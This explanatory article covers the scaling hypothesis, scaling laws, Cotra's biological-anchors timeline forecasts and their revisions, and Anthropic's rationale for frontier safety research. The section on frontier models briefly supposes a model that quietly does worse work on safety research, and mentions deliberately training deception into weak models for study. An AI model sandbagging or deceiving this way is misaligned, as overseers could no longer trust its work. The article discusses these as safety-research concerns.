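# How the scaling hypothesis shaped AI safety strategy and forecasting

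## What the scaling hypothesis says

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI systems become generally intelligent mainly through training with more computation and data, and that existing kinds of methods are enough, or nearly enough, to get there. The idea is older than today's chatbots, but it became hard to ignore in 2020. That January, researchers at OpenAI published measurements of how language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, improve with size. In May, the company announced GPT-3, which was about ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind. Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, GPT-3 could often do the task, although nobody had trained it to.

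People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe built much of their strategy on the scaling hypothesis. They used it to forecast when very powerful AI would arrive, to argue for doing safety research inside the companies that build the largest models, and to propose laws that apply to models based on the amount of computation used to train them.

### Counting compute

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a language model takes in text as tokens (short words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A standard procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

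Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the January paper, set out a rule of thumb that researchers still use. To make a prediction, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so two operations per parameter per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six:

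training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimate of the training compute, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives 3.14 × 10²³. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to do that many. The count omits the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because it typically adds less than a tenth.

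### The scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. This error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could vary its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and move the loss only slightly. Scale mattered a great deal, and in a very regular way. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss L followed the training compute C:

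L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how one cuts text into tokens. The small exponent means slow progress. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. What made people sit up was the regularity, since the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of bending.

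The scaling trend must eventually level off, because human text can't be predicted perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their own formulas would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, within a factor of ten, where their compute law would predict a lower loss than the available data could support. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, published four months later, used about a third of that compute.

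The clash arose because the 2020 recipe was wrong and added data too slowly. Given ten times the compute, it called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times the data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and concluded that size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the size of the adjustments made during training, which normally shrinks over a run. The 2020 experiments used one schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of their own.

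One of their fits shows why neither ingredient can do the work alone:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Adding parameters while holding the data fixed therefore cannot reduce the loss below E plus the third term.

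DeepMind tested the correction by training Chinchilla with the same compute it had used for Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter (GPT-3 had fewer than two). Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the original data, notes that other groups have confirmed that parameters and training tokens should grow roughly equally, though the best ratio depends on the quality of the text.

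Loss still depended on compute, but the same compute could now produce a better model. Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for improvements in methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. FLOP counts alone can reliably rank two models only if their developers used comparably good methods.

### From lower error to general intelligence

People often conflate three claims when they talk about "scaling": that error falls predictably with scale, that lower error leads to useful abilities, and that scale is enough for general intelligence. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim. Researchers have measured only the first effect, the fall in error, and GPT-3 continued the curve that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 well past the models they had trained.

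Researchers have only partly measured whether lower error brings useful abilities. Kaplan and colleagues left the question open and warned that a smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt to project benchmark scores for GPT-3's successors, had to extrapolate the scores themselves because no formula converted loss into performance on a task. Later figures do show abilities improving as loss falls. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (perplexity is the same measure as loss on a different scale). According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on private computer code, and models began to resolve open problems in mathematics once the figure reached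 about 0.76. The correlation is striking, but people found it in retrospect, and nobody had derived the 0.76 threshold from the scaling laws.

The classic statement of the full hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen in response to GPT-3. The strong form holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data. Branwen attributes a weak form to DeepMind at the time. It holds that compute matters, but researchers still have to invent the right algorithms, much as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time.

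Branwen's argument for the strong form is that the last small reductions in a text predictor's error are the valuable ones, because they require learning the hardest things. Early in training, a model learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together. Each of these lowers the error a lot and requires very little intelligence. Suppose one model then picks "he" or "she" at random and another always gets the pronoun right. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but he estimates that it changes the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, when a good model's total error is between one and two bits. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, lowers the error even less. To predict text as well as a person does, which he puts at about 0.7 bits per character, a model would have to learn all of this.

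Branwen admitted that the argument had never quite convinced him. Training might take more text than exists, the models might spend their capacity memorising facts, or the architecture might stall at a mediocre level. GPT-3 swayed him because its scaling curve had not bent where he expected and it could pick up tasks from examples without being specially designed to. When he asked what abilities a further 30% cut in loss would bring, he answered that he did not know and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did.

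Sceptics attacked this gap. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, laid out the enthusiasts' reasoning in order to reject it. It predicted that bigger models would remain comparatively weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of scaling them up. That prediction has held up poorly for AI in general, but it is harder to judge for next-token prediction alone, because the models now solving open problems have also had other kinds of training.

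Among people worried about AI risk, the hypothesis mattered even to those who gave it only a moderate chance of being true. It made progress look forecastable, since anyone who could estimate how much compute a world-changing system needs could also estimate when someone would be able to afford it. The "biological anchors" forecasts based their compute estimates on brains and evolution. The hypothesis also suggested that danger would probably come from systems like the existing ones, which gave safety researchers a reason to work on the largest models and was part of the case for founding the AI company Anthropic. And it identified one measurable input, compute, on which a government could set a legal threshold.

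### How far scaling has held

As of late 2026, the overview *AI scaling* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development, states that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. These inputs are still growing fast. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Developers have changed where they use compute. For years scaling mostly meant pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first models of its o1 series, which had also gone through reasoning training. This is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out long attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Reasoning training takes more compute per token than pretraining,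 because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts at least eight FLOP per parameter per token, compared with the usual six for pretraining. A reasoning model also uses more inference compute, the operations a trained model performs when it answers, because it works at length before replying.

The new training method had a large effect. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4o scores 129 and o1, released seven months later, scores 143. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to the new method rather than to a large increase in training compute. More pretraining had produced a smaller gain. GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model that OpenAI released in February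 2025, scored only 138. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and that GPT-5 then broke the pattern of making each GPT about a hundred times larger than the last. Some people inside AI companies began to doubt scaling altogether.

OpenAI says the losses of its models show a steep acceleration in 2026, so pretraining is contributing again (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). How much it contributes is disputed. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 paper and is now at Anthropic, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*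 (2026), he stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. His best evidence, as The Rupture Brief reports it, is that GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, near 0.904, while Anthropic's capability index puts them more than 15 points apart.

Nobody has a clean breakdown of the gains by source. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Crediting pretraining with the 6 points and reasoning with the other 8 doesn't really work, because the 6 include every other improvement in methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also points out that heavier reinforcement learning and greater inference compute arrived within the same few months, so the data cannot separate their effects.

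Inference is also the part whose cost recurs with every use, which has led some to argue that progress is becoming permanently more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is too little public data on how reinforcement learning scales to conclude much. Spending has still shifted toward inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and training combined, after putting a larger share into research and training the year before. Much of that inference goes to serving around a billion users.

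Another reason for caution about the faster trend is that the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works best. Progress continued at its old pace on a fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools. However, with only about a year of earlier data, a change would have been hard to detect.

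Under a strict reading of the strong hypothesis, capable behaviour would emerge from training ever larger networks, but the biggest jump since GPT-4 came from an additional training method, reinforcement learning. The hypothesis has done much better under a looser reading, because reinforcement learning was decades old by 2024 and Branwen had imagined giant text models as the backbone of systems that learn through it.

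## Forecasting AI from training compute

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines*. It became the best-known attempt to use the scaling hypothesis to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. The report estimated how much compute would be enough to train such a system, and then when somebody could pay for it.

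Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with economic growth accelerating tenfold to 20–30% a year. She estimated only the year in which a developer could first afford to train a single model with that effect. A summary by Epoch AI calls this date a "soft upper bound", because training one giant model is a brute-force approach and somebody may find a cheaper one sooner.

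### How much compute would be enough

The human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra estimated how much computation had gone into making a brain. Her six estimates are called the "biological anchors".

Two of Cotra's anchors are direct counts of computation. The lifetime anchor is the total computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra adjusted this figure upward because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave the anchor little weight because it implied that a project on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, had already had a good chance of producing transformative AI. The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. To estimate it, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any one time, each computing about as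 much as a nematode worm.

The other four anchors start from the brain's processing speed and use machine learning to work out a training cost:

training compute ≈ operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A person reads about three or four words in that time. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about as many operations per subjective second as a brain performs in one second. She then used scaling laws to calculate how many training examples a network with a given number of parameters would need.

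The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a text predictor this is about a second's worth, because the next word shows whether the prediction was right. A model learning to run a company might need a year's worth. Cotra considered this term her largest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges, each with its own anchor.

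| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
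| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is far too low | – | 10% |

Counted from the top of the table, the cumulative weight reaches half the total within the medium-horizon anchor. That anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is about a hundred billion times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### When someone could afford it

All these figures assume the methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would climb quickly to about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

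Multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, which is the quantity that has to grow. Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to 3 × 10³⁴ takes eleven factors of ten, so if effective compute grows g times a year, the wait is

years = 11 / log₁₀ g

Growth slows over time in Cotra's model. After 2025 her three trends multiply to only about 2.5 times a year, a rate at which closing the whole gap would take 28 years, and the limits on prices and spending slow growth further. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, instead gives the growth she expected as 3.6 times a year, which would close the gap in 20 years, by 2040. Her full calculation gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

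### Earlier dates

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, mainly because she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since that would soon lead to the other capabilities. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the shorter horizons more plausible. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

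DeepMind's Chinchilla result pushed Cotra toward longer timelines, even though it reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. Her method sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, so if a model of that size needs more data than she had assumed, training it takes more compute.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor model in 2023 that added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the next round of AI. This moved the median to 2043 and made the end of the process fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

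In 2025 John Crox checked the model's inputs against Epoch AI's data. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, which was impressive because they made them before the data centre boom. They were badly wrong about algorithms, which had improved by a factor of about 3 a year, not the 1.3 they had assumed. Effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, enough to close the gap in the simplified example in 11 years instead of 20. There is also little sign of the slowdown Cotra expected after 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

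Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image classifiers. It found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 system, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at a fixed benchmark, whereas nobody could yet aim at a transformative model. This adjustment explains only part of her error, because even a halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of only 1.7 times a year. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, since later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four components, she had "spent the least time" on this one.

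Alexander concludes that one bad parameter can ruin an otherwise good forecast, and that with corrected growth rates Davidson's model gives about 2030. Crox, however, puts growth in the original model at 2.5 times a year, not 3.6, and real-world growth at about 12 times. The 3.6 may average in the fast early growth in spending. Faster growth alone moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². Crox extrapolated the lower figure from his judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. About half of the revision therefore depends on a judgement that is much less certain than a measured growth rate.

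The anchors remain mostly untested. If effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since GPT-3, and algorithmic gains carry over from one scale to another, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. That is more than the lifetime anchor but still only about 1/200 of the next anchor up.

### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI risk for longer than almost anyone, criticized the whole method in December 2021. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about the requirements of one from those of the other. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he later summarized his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly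 false". If she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, he said, her dates were too late, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or the many people looking for something better would find it well before 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that month that he valued the framework mainly as a way to bound the date. The framework describes a route that would probably work if nothing better turned up. On this reading, he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it seemed, since both expected any surprise to come early. They still disagreed about whether a bound this loose justified publishing a median.

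Yudkowsky was right about the direction, but the new paradigm he thought likely has not arrived, unless the reasoning models of 2024 count. Astral Codex Ten calls them too small a break. Yudkowsky also doesn't seem to have foreseen how AI would develop. Just after ChatGPT's release in 2022, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce general AI and that general AI would take surprisingly long to arrive.

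The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who also wrote the sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, objected that the results of Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on Moore's law, the long decline in the price of computing. If prices keep falling for long enough, even a rerun of evolution becomes affordable, and the anchors hardly matter. AI then advanced so fast that the distant future of Moore's law mattered little. But nostalgebraist had also briefly noted that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and that forecast turned out to contain the biggest error.

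A less prominent criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, may be the most useful for anyone building such a model. He pointed out that Cotra used a range of values for the compute required but single values for how fast algorithms and prices would change. This made the model overconfident and helps explain why she gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

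Defenders say the framework is valuable because other people can change the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, but argued that its compute requirements were too high. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalled adjusting each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to his own taste and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can as easily yield 2030 as 2050, the intuition must come first. The reply was that playing with the model had changed the intuition. That is believable, but it defends the model as an aid to thinking, which is a more modest use than measuring when AI will arrive.

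### Did the late date steer the money?

Four years after his first attack, Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, made the more serious charge that Open Philanthropy and the Oxford researchers close to it had expected AI too late and underestimated the risk of catastrophe, and that these beliefs had controlled the funding. He recalled staff telling him in person that MIRI should expect decisions based roughly on the views in Cotra's report and in one by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner had held real power over grants before ChatGPT, and said that dissenters' freedom to speak would not count.

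The charge looks wrong about Oxford. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied with the results of an exercise he had run there in 2017. Eight people wrote down their probabilities without seeing one another's, and five of the eight medians fell between 2032 and 2035. But these results are weak evidence about Open Philanthropy, because the institute did not decide the foundation's grants.

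Evidence of Open Philanthropy's own expectations comes only from recollections. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered people around the foundation as generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Another reply in the LessWrong discussion held that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at early arrival and high risk, because staff thought such cases easier to influence. A funder who gives early arrival a 10% chance, about what Cotra's report gave it, may still spend most of the budget on that case if grants do the most good there. Cotra's announcement of the report stated that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

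Yudkowsky had anticipated the point about the 10%, and considers such statements part of the damage. He compared them to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within the week. His case is stronger on what the public was told than on how grants were made. One commenter described a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, for fear of drawing others into AI. If that was typical, the public saw a later date than many insiders believed. Grant records could show whether that date also influenced funding, but nobody in the dispute examined them.

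Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was bold for its time. In 2022, according to the same discussion, superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030.

### Forecasting in 2026

Most forecasters now start from what AI systems can already do. One popular measure is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system can complete about half the time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, put the best figure at about 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by spring 2026. It also reported that Cotra, who now works at METR, thought 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable.

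Despite the similar name, METR's time horizon differs from Cotra's effective horizon, which concerns the feedback a model needs during training. METR's results therefore don't rule out the short-horizon anchor, though Alexander infers that they do. Models trained largely to predict the next word can do work that takes people hours, which if anything suggests that long tasks don't require long-horizon training.

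The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's time horizon measure to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group was never happy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to such a system, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They track the speedup minus one, so going from 1.5 times as fast to 2 and then 3 times counts as two doublings. They have also tried extrapolating revenue.

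The group's forecast dates have moved a lot in a year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. With such a system, a company would do better to rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

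The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

They then tried several methods. Extrapolating "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Programmers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research gave late 2027. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027. The agreement among these dates is limited reassurance, because several of the methods rely on the same METR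 estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also say they published in a hurry and cannot yet explain why their earlier model was wrong.

Recent experience suggests that people tend to expect AI advances later than they arrive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize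 problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median respondent to one survey expected a 2025 score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. Todd blames his own early misses partly on not knowing whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a value between the slower and faster trends, but the faster one continued.

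Todd finds that most of the cautious forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. This matters for Cotra's date because she defined transformative AI by its economic effects. As Matthew Barnett pointed out in a reply to Yudkowsky, her definition requires the world economy to more than double within about four years. In December 2025, Barnett still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable by that standard, and his own median was 2045.

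## Anthropic's case for frontier safety research, and the charge that it feeds a race

If scaling was going to produce very capable AI within a few decades, people who feared such AI had to decide whether to work on the largest models or stay away from them. Anthropic's founders decided to build them. Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to start the company in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who say the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Most of the seven had worked on the 2020 scaling laws paper, on GPT-3, or on both.

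### The argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest statement of their reasoning, and it begins with scaling. In 2019 the future founders could still name several "walls" that might stop progress, including logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling images as well as text. By 2023 models had overcome several of them. Training a model also still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more.

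In a footnote, Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that the best models of early 2023 had used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. Extrapolating, it expected another 1,000-fold increase over the next five years. Many of the staff felt that a jump that large could bring human-level performance on most tasks. They concluded that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was greater than 10%.

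Starting from GPT-3's compute, these multipliers imply training runs of about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2028. That is close to Cotra's lifetime anchor, which she had given a weight of only 5%. Anthropic's staff reached their figure without comparing models to brains. They knew how much better each model had been than the last and guessed what a bigger jump would bring. They described this guess as informed intuition and the main source of disagreement among them. They also left out algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year, roughly the rate Crox later reported, five years of improvement would multiply the factor of 1,000 by 243.

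Anthropic then argued that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to reliably behave well. People might soon be unable to spot an AI's bad decisions, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Somebody therefore had to do the safety research, and Anthropic thought it had to involve frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time.

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. First, the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Third, researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow. Fourth, if future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably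 come only from large models.

These reasons do not equally justify working at the frontier. Work on safety methods requires a capable model, but not necessarily the most capable one. A group two years behind the frontier could test Constitutional AI well. The case for staying at the frontier rests mostly on the chance that new dangers will appear there first, in which case that group would find them two years late.

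Anthropic argued that paying for access to another company's model wasn't enough, because researchers needed to develop a model in-house to study its internals or retrain it. It concluded that an organisation that put safety first had to build frontier models itself. It admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed the deployment of dangerous technology.

Anthropic was unsure how hard it would be to make AI safe. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in power between countries. Its work on alignment, or making AI act as people intend, would then mostly bring AI's benefits sooner. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its research to matter most in this case.

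In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic said it would then collect evidence that safety methods fail and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It warned that this scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and said it should assume the pessimistic scenario was possible until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This would be hard for a company that sells AI, because it would have to recognise ambiguous evidence against its own product and then persuade its competitors.

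### Does the research need frontier models?

Safety research needs access to frontier models if some failures appear only in the newest ones. Suppose a company's latest model quietly did worse work on safety research than on other research, and the model before it did not. Researchers who had only the older model would not find the problem. Experience gives some support to the idea that newer models can fail in new ways. Language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023 and can now browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own, and Anthropic (2026) reports that new risks emerged with each new capability.

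However, this is a better argument for access to frontier models than for founding another company to build them. In the imagined case, safety researchers at the company that trained the model could find the failure themselves. Anthropic's defenders could answer that a company is more likely to look for such failures and publish them if it has a rival that competes on safety.

Researchers can also study some failures without a frontier model, and Anthropic never relied only on large models. In 2023 it planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too weak to do harm. Its interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, had their early successes on vision models and small language models. In one small language model, they found a mechanism that seemed to explain much of the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

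The claim that only a developer can get enough access has also weakened. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are embedded in the company and are meant to have access like an employee's. Such access could allow people who don't develop models to do much of the safety work, but only as long as companies grant it or the law requires them to.

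Researchers probably need frontier models to discover some new failures, and have much less need of them for studying failures they can reproduce in small models.

### The race charge

Critics make the more basic complaint that Anthropic's founders had already done much to start the race that made the company's research urgent.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao writes that Dario Amodei, who led safety research at OpenAI, wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with, so that people could shape its behaviour by giving it feedback. Making models larger seemed the way to get one. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the best available chips. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all of them at once, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred to scale gradually.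 By Hao's account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, because its lead would give it time to make the model safe before less careful rivals caught up.

The plan depended on keeping that lead, but OpenAI published its scaling laws and its description of GPT-3, and began selling access to the model in June 2020. Hao reports that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into large language models. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI, had already circulated a memo arguing for scaling up such models. Google's head of AI research urged his division to pool its compute and train one giant model. Researchers at Meta asked for more compute but failed to interest their leaders.

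Belief in scaling then affected when the group left OpenAI. If each generation of models would cost much more than the last, a new company had to start soon or it would never catch up. One of those who left told Hao that they were "on a clock". In April 2023, a month after Anthropic published its core views, TechCrunch reported that the company had told investors it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best existing AI. The model would need around 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic estimated that the best models had already used about that much, so the plan was to keep up with the frontier, at least in compute, whereas critics had expected a safety company to stay out of the competition entirely.

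### Would others have scaled anyway?

Hao disputes the usual reply that somebody else would soon have built GPT-3. Google had invented the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, but had not scaled it the same way. She concludes that, even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put unlimited money into scaling until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for a technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. Some critics guess that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI.

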